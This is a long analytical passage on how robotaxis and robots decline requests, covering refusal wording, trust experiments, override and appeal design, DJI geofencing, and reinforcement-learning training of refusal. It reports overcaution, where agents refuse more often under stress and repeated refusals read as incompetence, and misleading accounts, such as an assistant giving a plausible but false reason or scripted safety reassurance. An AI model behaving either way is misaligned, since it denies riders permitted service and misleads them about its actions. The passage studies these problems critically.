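| Police operation with private details | "We can't take you to Mill Street at the moment, and we can't share the reason. We'll check again at 9.30 p.m. and message you. Until then, we can take you to the central library, or back to your pickup point free of charge. Tap Support to speak to a person." |

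The alternative has to suit the reason for declining. If roadworks had closed the street to cars, the operator could offer to drop the rider at the edge of the zone, a short walk from the restaurant. With a gas leak, the same offer would send the rider towards the danger on foot.

In the police case, the robotaxi should not invent a harmless reason such as roadworks. A rider who believes it might try to walk round the roadworks and end up in the middle of the operation. Riders who discover one invented reason also have less cause to believe a later notice about a gas leak.

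The operator should mention police advice only if the police presence is already public, because even the word "police" could warn a suspect. For a secret operation, it should use the same wording as for other confidential closures, such as those caused by a threat against a passenger. If "we can't share the reason" appeared only during police operations, regular riders would soon work out what it meant. The map shouldn't show a red circle around one house, because that would give away the location. If people on foot are in danger, though, the police have to warn them openly, and the app should pass the warning on.

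### Experiments on how robots decline

Kuzmenko and Shvai tested refusals on 54 people, using ten short written scenarios in which someone asked a robot to do something clearly risky in a setting such as a hospital, warehouse or office. Participants saw all ten, each with one of three responses chosen at random: the robot complied, refused empathically by expressing concern about harm, or refused constructively by proposing a safer alternative. For example, when a supervisor asked for an overloaded crate, the constructive robot offered to bring a dolly.

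Participants then rated the robot on seven-point scales. Their mean trust was 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. They judged constructive refusals the safest and empathic refusals the most empathic.

The ratings for complying and refusing differ by more than three points, but those for the two refusals differ by only 0.09. Each response received about 180 ratings, and if individual ratings typically varied by 1.2 points, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.09 about half the time. A better reason to prefer the constructive refusal is that it gets the crate moved.

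The study didn't test a bare "no", so it can't show how much giving a reason or an alternative increases trust. It also can't show how people react to a mistaken refusal, because every scenario was clearly risky and participants could see that the robot was right to refuse. If a robot refuses to lift a light crate because it misread the label, "I'm worried this is unsafe" may only irritate the user.

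The sample was also narrow. The mean age was 22, most participants lived in Ukraine, and about 41 per cent had some experience of robotics. Kuzmenko and Shvai, who used the ratings to help build their simulator, want to repeat the estimates with a more diverse group.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) studied how stern a robot's refusal should be. They showed 58 Americans videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot answered with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("It's wrong!"). Each participant watched all four combinations of request and reply.

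Participants found the rebuke far too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and only this combination made the robot clearly less likeable. There was weak evidence that the question was too mild for the request about the wallet, but asking it did not make the robot noticeably less likeable. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the gentle side.

A gentle refusal seems right for robotaxis, since many riders who ask for an illegal stop haven't noticed the sign. But a question is a poor way to refuse in a moving car, because "Are you sure you want to stop here?" sounds like an offer to stop. The wording should be gentle but make the refusal clear.

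Other people in the car may hear the reason for a refusal. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022), a paper on how harshly robots should respond to misconduct, points out that a rebuke can make someone look bad in front of others. If a car won't start because a rider seems underage, the operator should send the reason to the rider's phone instead of announcing it in front of their friends.

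A newer experiment followed trust over time. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting computer game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was getting someone out of the building. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals:

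| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The true reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. An operator that surveyed riders only in the first minute after a refusal could wrongly conclude that explanations don't help.

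However, each group had only 19 players, and on a longer questionnaire trust fell by about six points in both. The messages also differed in more than the reason, because "I'm busy" is curt and the longer message implied that the robot would come back. The players also had to keep working with the robot, which gave it time to win back their trust, whereas a robotaxi passenger can get out and not order another.

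Research on car passengers supports giving reasons. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car agent should speak, summarises earlier findings that explaining why a car acts can improve understanding and trust more than only describing the action. Passengers' opinions of an explanation also depended on whether it was correct.

Good wording probably can't make up for refusing too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of AI systems that decline to answer questions, suggests that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. One of Deng and He's riders already saw operators this way, and thought they were staying in their comfort zone when they suspended service in extreme weather.

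### True reasons and plausible ones

A stated reason is true if it led the system to its decision, but it can be plausible just by fitting what the user can see. We can check whether a reason is true by asking what the system would have done without the stated cause. If a car stopped because of a cyclist, it would have kept going had the cyclist not been there.

Suppose a car stops two blocks from a theatre because officials have just declared an avoidance area, and there happens to be a queue of traffic ahead. The rider asks the car's spoken assistant why they have stopped. The assistant has no information about the avoidance area, so it answers that traffic is heavy. The rider can see the traffic, but it isn't the reason for the stop, because the car would have stopped on an empty street too. She waits for the queue to clear when she should be making other plans.

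Human support staff can also give a plausible reason that may not be the real one. A support employee told Sam Schwartz there was a "huge blockage" near his hotel. There may have been one, but Waymo later attributed the stop to its own restriction.

A true statement can also be too general to explain a particular action. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a driverless car that runs a stop sign and tells its horrified passenger, "Driving is optimized for efficiency." That could apply to any of the car's trips, so it doesn't explain why the car ran the stop sign.

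The software should record the reason for a refusal when it makes the decision, for example "avoidance order, ends 9.10 p.m.", so that the user gets the true reason. The operator can then write the notice from that record, and auditors can later check the notice against the logs. An assistant may make the wording friendlier but shouldn't add other reasons.

Explaining a decision is harder when a learned model makes it, because there may be no short reason to record. The screen can still show what the car detected, such as cones across the lane, but it shouldn't imply that the cones alone caused the stop. If nobody knows the cause yet, the notice should say so: "The car has stopped and we don't yet know why. A member of staff is checking and will speak to you within a minute."

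### What an in-car assistant may say and change

Waymo's spoken assistant can't give a rider the true reason for a stop because it has no access to real-time driving data. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced the assistant, a version of Google's Gemini, in July for the Ojai, a robotaxi the company designed for ride-hailing. Riders press an icon to talk to it. It can adjust the temperature, answer general questions and request a pull-over, but it can't otherwise control the car's movement or route. It was available to all Ojai riders by 24 August and could also tell them their destination and arrival time, according to Alvarez's *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (2026).

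An early draft of the assistant's instructions gives more detail. Wong, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, describes finding the draft, more than 1,200 lines long, in Waymo's app code. Dataconomy (2025) reproduces a 24 December 2025 post about the discovery. That was months before the launch, so the released version may differ.

The draft forbids the assistant to explain, confirm, deny or speculate about what the car is doing. If a rider asks, the assistant must decline to answer and offer a general reassurance about safety. The ban on speculation is sensible for an assistant without driving data, but the reassurance is less helpful because the rider still doesn't know why the car has stopped. It would be better for the assistant to offer to call rider support, who might be able to find out. The draft already gives it a function for making that call.

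The script for nervous riders is worse. If a rider asks whether the car is driving safely, the assistant says that the car sees all around and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it sees. Elliot Slade could have received that answer while his Waymo was weaving past workers in a closed freeway lane. The assistant has no driving data, so it has no grounds for reassuring anyone about a particular moment. It should say it can't tell, and offer to pull over or call support.

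The draft also responds poorly to some requests to stop. A rider who said "stop here" would get a decent refusal, hearing that the assistant couldn't stop the car but that the screen had a pull-over button for urgent stops. But a rider who made the more urgent request "Can I get out now?" during the trip would hear only that they could leave when the car stopped at the destination. Letting riders request a pull-over by voice, as the released assistant does, should fix this if the assistant recognises both phrasings.

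When a rider asks to get out on the other side of the street, the assistant in the draft replies that it can't change the drop-off "just yet" and directs them to the app. "Yet" refers to a feature the company may add one day, but a rider could easily take it to mean in a minute or two.

Electrek (2026) reports that Grok, the assistant in Tesla's private cars, can handle navigation as well as phone calls, music and climate control. One of Deng and He's riders wanted to be able to ask a robotaxi for a new destination or an extra stop and have the system check whether it was feasible. An assistant that can make these changes should put each request through the same checks as the app, and give the recorded reason if a check fails.

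Letting the assistant answer follow-up questions from that record would also help, because a fixed notice can't cover everything a rider might want to know about a closed street, such as whether it is open to pedestrians or which side the entrance is on. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) points out that existing explanation systems decide for the passenger which question to answer. The researchers instead showed people 30-second driving videos and collected their questions.

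### Wording for riders with different needs

A blind rider can't read a notice on the screen and may not find the icon that starts the assistant, so the car should announce a refusal aloud without waiting for a question. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people described trusting strangers as part of daily life. One said that if they can't see the driver, the car "might as well be driverless". Their trust had limits, though, and the study concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping it.

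"Outside the pharmacy" is little help to someone who can't see the pharmacy. A spoken notice should add which side of the car the kerb is on and which way to walk. Waymo's wayfinding feature on iPhones shows a compass direction and a distance, but a blind rider would need to hear them.

Spoken notices also have to be short. Waymo's draft instructions limit the assistant's spoken answers to one or two sentences, too few for all five parts of a good refusal. The car could announce, "We can't enter Green Street because of a gas leak. Would you like to go somewhere else?" The screen and the rider's phone should show the full text at the same time for deaf riders and anyone who missed the announcement.

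Deaf riders also need a way to reach a person without speaking. Waymo's *Contact Support* offers help by phone, chat and email at all hours, but it recommends calling for immediate assistance and describes chat as good for simple questions. For a deaf rider in a stopped car, chat has to work for urgent problems too.

The same page offers in-app support only in English, which is a serious gap in a city like Los Angeles. An operator can have people translate its standard notices in advance, and 40 notices in ten languages would be only 400 short texts. Free-form translation by an assistant is riskier, because one small error could turn "don't walk into the area" into its opposite. Street names should stay untranslated so riders can match them to the signs. Support staff will need interpreters for live calls.

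An alternative stop is no use to a rider who can't walk from it. One of Deng and He's riders got out beside a guardrail 200 metres long and had to walk along the road beside passing cars. He had chosen the spot himself, but the app didn't show the rail. Someone dropped off at the middle of such a rail, opposite their door, would have to walk 100 metres to the end and 100 metres back, which would take more than seven minutes at one mile an hour. The map might show the door as a few steps away.

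The notice should therefore give the distance along the path the rider would actually take. For a rider who has asked to minimise walking, it might read: "The nearest place this car can stop is a 200-metre walk from the entrance, and the route has steps. We can send a van with a human driver to take you to the door in 12 minutes, at no extra cost. You can wait in this car."

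## Override and appeal

Including a human contact in a refusal notice helps a rider only if that person can do something about the refusal. Waymo itself set the restriction that kept Sam Schwartz's car from finishing the trip to his hotel, but there is no sign that the employee who told him to book another ride could have overridden it.

### Three routes

| Route | Refusals it suits | How quickly it must work |
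|---|---|---|
| The user lifts the refusal | Those that protect only the user, from a minor risk they know about, or only the user's own timetable | A few seconds |
| A person at the operator lifts it | Those based on the operator's own rules, or on a fact that may be out of date | Two or three minutes |
| Someone reviews it afterwards | Suspended accounts, fares, lost property, bad rules and unserved areas | Days |

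A rider who wants to get out beside a puddle should be able to lift the refusal with one tap.

The second route has to work while the car waits, and at a busy kerb the car may wait only two minutes. By then the rider will probably have given up and started walking.

Reviewing a refusal afterwards is enough if the operator can still put things right, for example by restoring an account. A later review can't help someone who has already missed a job interview. For each kind of refusal, the operator should consider whether a remedy would still help the next day. If it wouldn't, someone on duty has to be able to decide the appeal the same day.

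Nobody at the operator can lift some refusals, such as one based on a fire department's closure. The first agent should tell the rider this immediately, because passing them to a supervisor only wastes their time. (Claimed emergencies need the faster procedure described earlier.)

### What an override should specify

A Waymo agent could have let Schwartz's car continue to the hotel only if the operator had already decided who may lift the restriction. The manager who created it knows the most about it but may be off duty. It would help if managers had to record, when they create a restriction, which staff may lift it and on what evidence.

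It is easy to check the identity of an agent who has logged in, and much harder to check that of a caller. Slavkovik and colleagues want designers to track security risks as well as liability, and an override is an obvious target for an impostor. If a caller claims to be a police officer, the agent can call back on a number the operator already holds. A household robot could ask for confirmation on the owner's phone, so that a visiting child can't approve a request by sounding confident.

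An override should be only as broad as the problem requires. The agent might allow one car to drive two named blocks to the hotel entrance and drop off its passengers, but the car would still stop for a crowd in the road. A general instruction to ignore restrictions would be dangerous because it could also cancel a closure that the fire department had ordered a minute earlier.

The override should expire at the drop-off or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. Otherwise it would also apply to the next rider, for whom nobody approved it.

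The log should show who asked, who decided, which limit they lifted, what evidence they looked at, and what happened next. It should also include requests that staff turned down, since those are the ones riders will appeal.

Liability should normally stay with the operator, whose staff made the decision. A user who overrides a refusal can fairly bear a loss they knew about and that falls only on them, such as wet shoes.

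### Why a rider's promise does not protect a pedestrian

Slavkovik and colleagues would not let users accept liability for a danger to other people, because bystanders can't consent to the risk. This limit is important because developers could easily add an "I accept responsibility" button to an app.

Under Waymo's October 2023 terms of service (Waymo, 2023), riders agree to cover the company's losses from claims that arise from their negligence or from breaking its rules. Such a promise determines whether Waymo or the rider pays, but an injured pedestrian never signed the agreement and could still sue Waymo. Tapping the button also doesn't shorten the car's stopping distance.

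A rider who promises to pay for any injury may still not be careful. Suppose an override adds a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a pedestrian, at a cost of $5 million. The pedestrian's expected loss is $5. A rider with only $20,000 to lose has an expected loss of two cents, so they would gain by pressing the button to save a minute. The figures are invented, but nearly all riders are in this position, because they couldn't pay for a serious injury.

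An operator that could pass its liability to riders would also have less reason to keep its cars from doing dangerous things.

### How DJI let pilots unlock restricted zones

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, has more experience with overrides than any robotaxi company. It voluntarily introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot, and would not enter restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015).

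In 2015, DJI announced a system that let pilots lift some of these refusals themselves. In some zones, the drone only gave a warning. Around airports, pilots could unlock the area with a verified account. At launch, they could not unlock the most sensitive places, such as Washington, D.C., according to the drone dealer heliguy. Pilot Institute, a training company, describes a later version in which pilots could fly in such zones with written approval from the proper authority.

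To verify an account, the pilot gave a card or mobile phone number. DJI told pilots that they were responsible for making sure they had permission to fly. The check therefore gave DJI some way to trace the pilot, but it didn't establish whether the pilot was allowed to fly there.

The scope of each override was better designed. Drone Pilot Ground School (2026) explains that a pilot chooses a zone, enters the flight controller's serial number and picks a date. The unlock lasts 72 hours, more than 200 times as long as a 20-minute flight. For unusual jobs, heliguy's *How to unlock GEO zones on your DJI Drone* describes a custom request, in which the applicant passes a background check, lists the drones and pilots, and draws the area on a map.

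On 13 January 2025, the drone maker DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. A pilot who approaches one of these zones now gets an alert in the app and can keep flying. DJI (2025) explained that aviation rules had matured since 2013, that drones could now be identified remotely, and that the person flying was ultimately responsible. US law allowed the change because the Federal Aviation Administration does not require geofencing, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

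PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025) summarises an interview in which Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, gave two more reasons. He said a Cessna doesn't prevent its pilot from flying anywhere, so a drone shouldn't either. He also said the blocks had delayed emergency services that needed a drone in the air at once, for instance to find a child at risk of hypothermia.

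The delays are a serious problem, but they are mainly a reason to give emergency services a faster override. DJI could have given police and fire departments standing permission and kept the block for everyone else. The Cessna comparison is reasonable for drones, whose pilots are legally responsible for the flight, but it doesn't apply to robotaxi riders, who are more like passengers in the Cessna.

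What happened after the change is hard to establish. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives these counts of reported sightings near American airports:

| Period | Reported sightings | DJI's no-fly zones in the US |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 382 | Blocks |
| April to June 2025 | 617 | Warnings |
| October to December 2025 | 304 | Warnings |
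| April to June 2026 | 601 | Warnings |

The near-doubling in the headline comes from comparing spring with winter, when people fly less. Sightings fell slightly from spring 2025 to spring 2026, and the last quarter of 2025 was about 20 per cent below the same quarter of 2019. These same-season comparisons show no sign of a surge, but the figures include no 2024 baseline, they cover every make of drone, and many sightings may be mistaken. After a United crew reported a possible drone near Newark in June 2026, the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised one.

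DJI had already made the change in several European countries, where Welsh said it had shown no evidence of increased risk. However, mandatory no-fly zones stayed in place around UK airports, according to The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*, which would have kept the block in some of the places where it mattered most.

In the best-known accident, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles on 9 January 2025, four days before DJI removed the blocks, so it doesn't settle the matter either. DroneXL (2026) reports that the pilot's defence argued geofencing had failed to stop him. He was still responsible, and AIN (2025) reports that he was sentenced to prison, home confinement and more than $150,000 in fines and restitution. His case is a warning about blocks as well as overrides, because people may stop checking the rules if they expect the machine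 to do it.

### Speed limiters that drivers can override

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with the local limit. Manufacturers can choose a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or a system that slows the car, but Regulation 2019/2144 requires that the driver be able to exceed the speed the system prompts. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car is started.

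A European driver can therefore override the system at once, for any reason, as often as they like. The main argument for this is that the system gets speed limits from signs and maps and can get them wrong, for example by detecting a limit of 30 on a motorway, and the driver shouldn't be held to a mistaken limit.

A 2025 Washington State law is stricter with some drivers whose licences the state has suspended for dangerous speeding. From January 2029, their cars must have a speed-limiting device, which they can override only three times a month.

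The great advantage of a ration is that nobody has to judge the driver's reason while the car is moving. The driver gets the extra speed immediately but has a reason to save overrides, because each use leaves fewer for later. The drawback is that a ration limits the number of overrides without accounting for danger, so passing a slow lorry and racing through a suburb might each use up one. A driver who has used the month's three overrides by the 20th has none left for a real emergency, and one who still has all three on the 31st can waste them.

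Both laws let a driver override a limit that protects other people. A robotaxi rider should never be able to do this. The difference is justified because a driver has a licence, is watching the road, and can be prosecuted for speeding, while a rider may be looking at their phone.

Operators can still borrow from both. If a user switches off a refusal, it should return on the next trip, as it does in the European system. Rations suit requests whose only downside is that they cost the operator money. A rider might get three extra five-minute waits a month without explaining why they are late.

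### Waymo's support path

According to Waymo's January 2026 filing, agents try to resolve a problem during the first contact, with help from an escalation lead, and pass it to a team drawn from several departments if it needs more investigation. The company says it acknowledges emails within 24 hours and typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds.

Waymo creates a case record for every contact and sorts the records by type of problem. It uses them to keep its answers consistent and to spot trends. People who have never taken a ride can use a web form, and rider support follows up within 24 hours. This is valuable for a cyclist or shopkeeper who has a complaint but no app to send it through.

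The path is quite good for getting help but less convincing as an appeal. Waymo commits to a deadline for replying but not for deciding, so a rider could get a reply in 40 seconds and still have no decision a week later. It also doesn't promise written reasons or a reviewer who had no part in the first decision, and it doesn't specify which limits an agent may lift.

### The suitcase at San José airport

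On 27 April 2026, Di Jin took his first Waymo, from Sunnyvale to San José airport. He got out and pressed the button to open the boot, but it stayed shut, and the car drove away with his suitcase. He called support straight away, and the agent told him that the car was on its way to the depot in San Francisco and couldn't be turned round (SFist, 2026).

Jin flew to San Diego without his clothes or work notes. Later that day, Waymo emailed him that his luggage was safe at the depot, but that the company was "unable to cover the cost of shipping labels or courier fees" (SharonKurheg, 2026, *Man Took Waymo to Airport; Car Drove Off With His Luggage*). It offered him two free rides to fetch the suitcase, a round trip of about two hours from Sunnyvale, according to SFist.

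The passenger went to a local television station, KNTV. On Friday, Waymo called him and agreed to ship the suitcase for free, according to KFI AM 640's *Passenger Says Robotaxi Drove Away With His Suitcase Still In The Trunk* (2026). The order of events suggests that the publicity changed Waymo's decision, but nobody outside the company can be sure.

All three routes failed Jin. The boot button should have let him stop the car himself before it left with his suitcase, but it did nothing. The agent answered but either couldn't or wouldn't send the car back. The later review reached a fair result, but only after four days and the involvement of a television station.

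It isn't clear why the car couldn't return. It might have been low on charge, or the agent might have had no tool for redirecting an empty car. If it was two miles away when Jin reached the agent, driving back at 25 miles an hour would have taken about five minutes. Waymo would have avoided the postage and the news coverage if the agent had been able to send the car back.

Waymo also seems to have misclassified the incident as lost property. Its plan for items left behind is meant for riders who forget things, and it includes sending the car to a company facility. Jin had tried to get his suitcase out, and he told NBC Bay Area, SFist's source, that he had explained to Waymo that this was "not lost and found". Once an agent had filed the suitcase as lost property, the usual policy applied, under which Waymo isn't responsible for the item.

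It isn't clear whether Jin got out too early. The technology columnist Kurt Knutsson points out that, according to Waymo's help pages, the boot may not open if a rider gets out before the car has officially pulled over and ended the trip. Waymo didn't comment on whether this had happened, but a reviewer could have checked the car's log in minutes. Even if Jin did get out early, the car shouldn't have left while someone was pressing the boot button.

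In November, Stefano Scalia found a loaded pistol in a Waymo in San Francisco. He said the first agent told him that weapons weren't allowed, as if the gun were his. He pleaded for someone more senior, and said that person planned to tell the police he was in a Waymo with a gun. Waymo disputes part of this. It told KQED that a specialist assured him he was innocent and told the police he had found the gun and was waiting outside, unarmed (*Waymo Says It’s Reviewing Customer Service After Passenger Finds Loaded Gun*, 2026).

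By either account, Scalia had to get past an agent who had matched the word "gun" to a rule. He said he too was offered two free rides (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *New Excuse for Being Late Just Dropped*). Waymo is reviewing its customer support. Two complaints that reached the news can't show how often the appeal path fails, but both riders needed an agent who would listen to the facts before choosing a category.

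### Is there a legal right to reasons or a human review?

For an ordinary refused destination, apparently not. Several laws come close, but each leaves a gap.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that software makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed under a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, contest the result, and ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

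A drop-off around the corner is very unlikely to be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A street closure also applies to everybody, and a manager may have drawn it by hand, so it is hardly an automated decision about one rider. A permanent ban from the service is more likely to qualify, especially for a blind rider who relies on it to get to work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, but those drivers had lost their income. Britain's version of the rule, rewritten in 2025, is also limited to significant decisions.

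Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain listed high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Robotaxi bookings are not on the list, and the article expressly excludes safety components used in managing road traffic.

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not transport. The state's Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to let passengers contact staff during a ride, but being able to reach staff doesn't guarantee that they will review a refusal.

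Drivers now have stronger rights than riders. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person who works through an app can demand written reasons when the platform suspends their account and can have the decision reviewed. The platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law.

A rider can still go to court or arbitration, but rarely has much to gain. Under Waymo's October 2023 terms, most disputes go to private arbitration unless the rider opts out within 30 days of first accepting the terms. The rider may have to pay up to $250 to file. Waymo generally limits its liability to the price of the ride and excludes the cost of a replacement, although these limits don't apply to injury or property damage caused by its negligence. A rider who paid $25 for a ride that stopped short, and then $30 for a taxi, might therefore pay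 $250 to file a claim that would generally recover no more than $25.

Small claims court is cheaper, and the terms still allow riders to use it. Filing a small claim in California costs $30 to $75, which makes little sense for a $25 fare but might be worth it for a suitcase full of work clothes. Some riders also have a claim under discrimination law, but they would have to argue that the refusal was discriminatory, and they may not know why they were refused.

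### A recommended path

Since the law requires so little, the operator has to set its own deadlines. These are proposals, and an operator should test them before promising them to riders:

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Give the recorded reason, and offer an override if the user may lift the refusal | The software | At once |
| Answer the rider, and stop the car from taking them or their property further away | Any support agent | 60 seconds |
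| Lift the refusal, or explain why nobody at the operator can | An agent authorised for that limit | Two more minutes |
| Give a second opinion, if the rider asks for one | A shift supervisor | Five more minutes |
| Pay for a taxi, courier or refund, up to a fixed sum | Any support agent | The same day |
| Review a suspended account | Someone who took no part in the decision | Three days |
| Review any other refusal, with written reasons | Someone who took no part in the decision | Seven days |
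| Review the operator's final answer | The regulator or an independent complaints body | 30 days |

The second stage would have helped Jin most. An agent should be able to hold an empty car, or call it back, before anyone works out whose fault the problem is. If the rider is wrong, the operator has lost a few minutes of an empty car's time. A car with passengers should find a safe place before stopping.

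The fixed sum matters because small remedies lose much of their value while a rider waits for approval. If any agent could spend $100, Waymo could have sent Jin's suitcase to San Diego on Monday evening. Two one-hour robotaxi rides may well have been worth more than the postage.

Human review at this scale is affordable. If one in 1,000 of Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California led to an appeal, and each appeal took half an hour, the reviews would take about 25 hours a day, or the work of four reviewers. Ten times as many appeals would need 40 reviewers, which is still a small team for a fleet of thousands.

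Reviewers need the power to change rules as well as refund fares. If 30 riders appeal because robotaxis refused to use a street that has reopened but is still marked closed on the map, the reviewer should have the closure removed that day instead of sending each rider an apology.

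## Training a robot to refuse the right requests

A reviewer can delete an outdated road closure from the map in minutes, but a model's learned tendency to refuse is much harder to remove because no single training example causes it. An operator should therefore decide early which refusals to write as rules and which to train.

### What to fix and what to train

Fixed limits belong outside the learned model. A separate program can check each request against the permit boundary, the service area, avoidance areas, the rider limit and the kerbs where stopping is illegal. The model should not be able to change the result. Training suits tasks that nobody can write rules for in advance, such as working out which entrance a rider means by "the side with the flags", deciding whether to ask a question first, and wording a refusal.

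*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a voice assistant for cars in which a language model proposes an action and executable rules derived from the manufacturer's written policy check it. The draft instructions for Waymo's assistant relied on prose instead. According to The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook*, they typically describe a situation and then the behaviour Waymo wants. Prose is quick to change, but a language model may not follow it every time.

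For *Jev with Foresight*, Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) built a simulated car that responds to passengers' requests. Software predicts the result of each possible manoeuvre over the next two seconds, and a decision model called Jev then picks one. Jev's instructions forbid any manoeuvre marked as dangerous if a safe one exists, and the paper reports how often it follows them.

When the car was merging onto a main road and had a safe option, Jev followed this instruction in 98.7 per cent of decisions. But the car decides twice a second, so at that rate it would break the instruction about three times every two minutes.

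A hard filter, which deletes the dangerous options before the model chooses, would have prevented all of those breaches but few of the crashes. Only one of the 12 collisions followed a choice that broke the instruction. In eight, a car trapped near the end of the slip road had gone several steps without a safe option. The learned part of the system therefore has to keep the car out of situations where every option is bad. For a robotaxi, that might mean turning down a trip into a street that will close before the car can leave.

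### How the EED Gym works

Kuzmenko and Shvai built their simulator, the EED Gym (for "Empathic Ethical Disobedience"), to train and compare robots that sometimes have to refuse. It has no physical objects. A simulated person issues a series of commands, each with a certain risk, and the robot responds to them one at a time:

1. The robot receives an estimate of the command's risk from 0 to 1, its current threshold for refusing, the person's trust, two measures of their mood, and a description of their personality.
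2. It chooses one of seven actions. It can comply, refuse plainly, refuse with a neutral explanation, refuse empathically, refuse constructively, ask a clarifying question, or propose an alternative without refusing.
3. If it complies with a risky command, a safety violation may follow. The chance depends on the simulated person.
4. The person's trust and mood change. Trust rises after a safe outcome or an explanation and falls after a violation, while a plain refusal worsens their mood.
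5. The robot receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely in similar situations.

The risk estimate is the true risk plus a random error:

p̂ = p + ε, where ε has a standard deviation of σ

The simulator keeps the result between 0 and 1, and a clarifying question halves σ for the next step.

Leaving out some smaller terms for blame and style, the reward is

R = task progress − violation − refusal − question − trust outside the target range + explanation + alternative + justified refusal

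Each term has its own weight, with safety counting most, then the task, then the social terms. The penalty for refusing discourages the robot from rejecting everything to avoid violations. The trust term penalises too much trust as well as too little, with a target of about 0.7. This is sensible because people who trust a robot completely may stop checking what it does. However, the trust term didn't work very well, as average trust among familiar users ended between 0.94 and 0.99.

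### Masking and the Lagrangian method

The first of the four learned agents used a standard form of trial-and-error learning with no extra safety method.

A second added a memory of earlier steps. The other two added action masking and the Lagrangian method, which both discourage unsafe compliance.

Action masking removes forbidden actions before the robot chooses. If π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and m(a) is 0 for a forbidden action and 1 for any other, the new probability is

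π′(a) = m(a)π(a) / Σ m(b)π(b)

where the sum covers every action b.

The Lagrangian method leaves every action available but puts a price on violations. Training maximises

E[ΣR] − λ(E[ΣC] − d)

where E means the average over many episodes, C is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, d is the number of violations allowed per episode, and λ is the price. A common way to adjust the price after each round of training is

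λ ← max(0, λ + η(average violations − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the robot exceeds its allowance and falls when it stays below it.

Suppose a household robot is asked to carry a pan of hot oil past a toddler, and has a 50 per cent chance of complying, 20 per cent of refusing, 20 per cent of asking a question and 10 per cent of proposing an alternative. If the mask forbids complying, the other three probabilities immediately double to 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

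Suppose a robot trained with the Lagrangian method earns one point for complying with a request, with a 25 per cent chance of a violation, and nothing for refusing. If the penalty per violation is 2, complying is worth 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points, so the robot learns to comply. If it averages 0.3 violations per episode against an allowance of 0.1, and η is 5, the penalty rises by 5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1, to 3. After two more such rounds the penalty is 5, complying is worth −0.25 points, and the robot learns to refuse.

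The Lagrangian method controls only the average, so a robot could stay within its allowance by handling common commands carefully and a rare one badly. It is therefore better suited to softer choices, such as how often to interrupt a rider with a question, and unsuitable for a permit boundary or an avoidance area, where a single breach matters. A mask can enforce a hard limit, but only if the system correctly detects that the limit applies.

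### Results with familiar and unfamiliar users

Kuzmenko and Shvai first tested the agents with the four simulated personalities used in training. They then stress-tested them with three new personalities and with disturbances such as much larger errors in the risk estimate.

They scored refusals with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the robot's refusals that were justified, and recall is the share of requests it should have refused that it did refuse. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it reaches 1 only if the robot makes every justified refusal and no others.

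| Agent | Unsafe compliance, familiar / stress | Refusals per episode, familiar / stress | F1, familiar / stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.81 / 0.69 |
| With memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.79 / 0.63 |
| Masked | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.79 / 0.71 |
| Lagrangian | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.77 / 0.70 |

All four kept unsafe compliance below 2 per cent with familiar users. Under stress, the plain agent refused almost twice as often, but its unsafe compliance rose nearly sixfold. An operator that saw only the rise in refusals might think the robot had become safer.

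Kuzmenko and Shvai say in their abstract that masking eliminates unsafe compliance, but their tables show that some remained. Masking did best under stress, but it beat the plain agent by only 1.6 percentage points and added about three refusals per episode.

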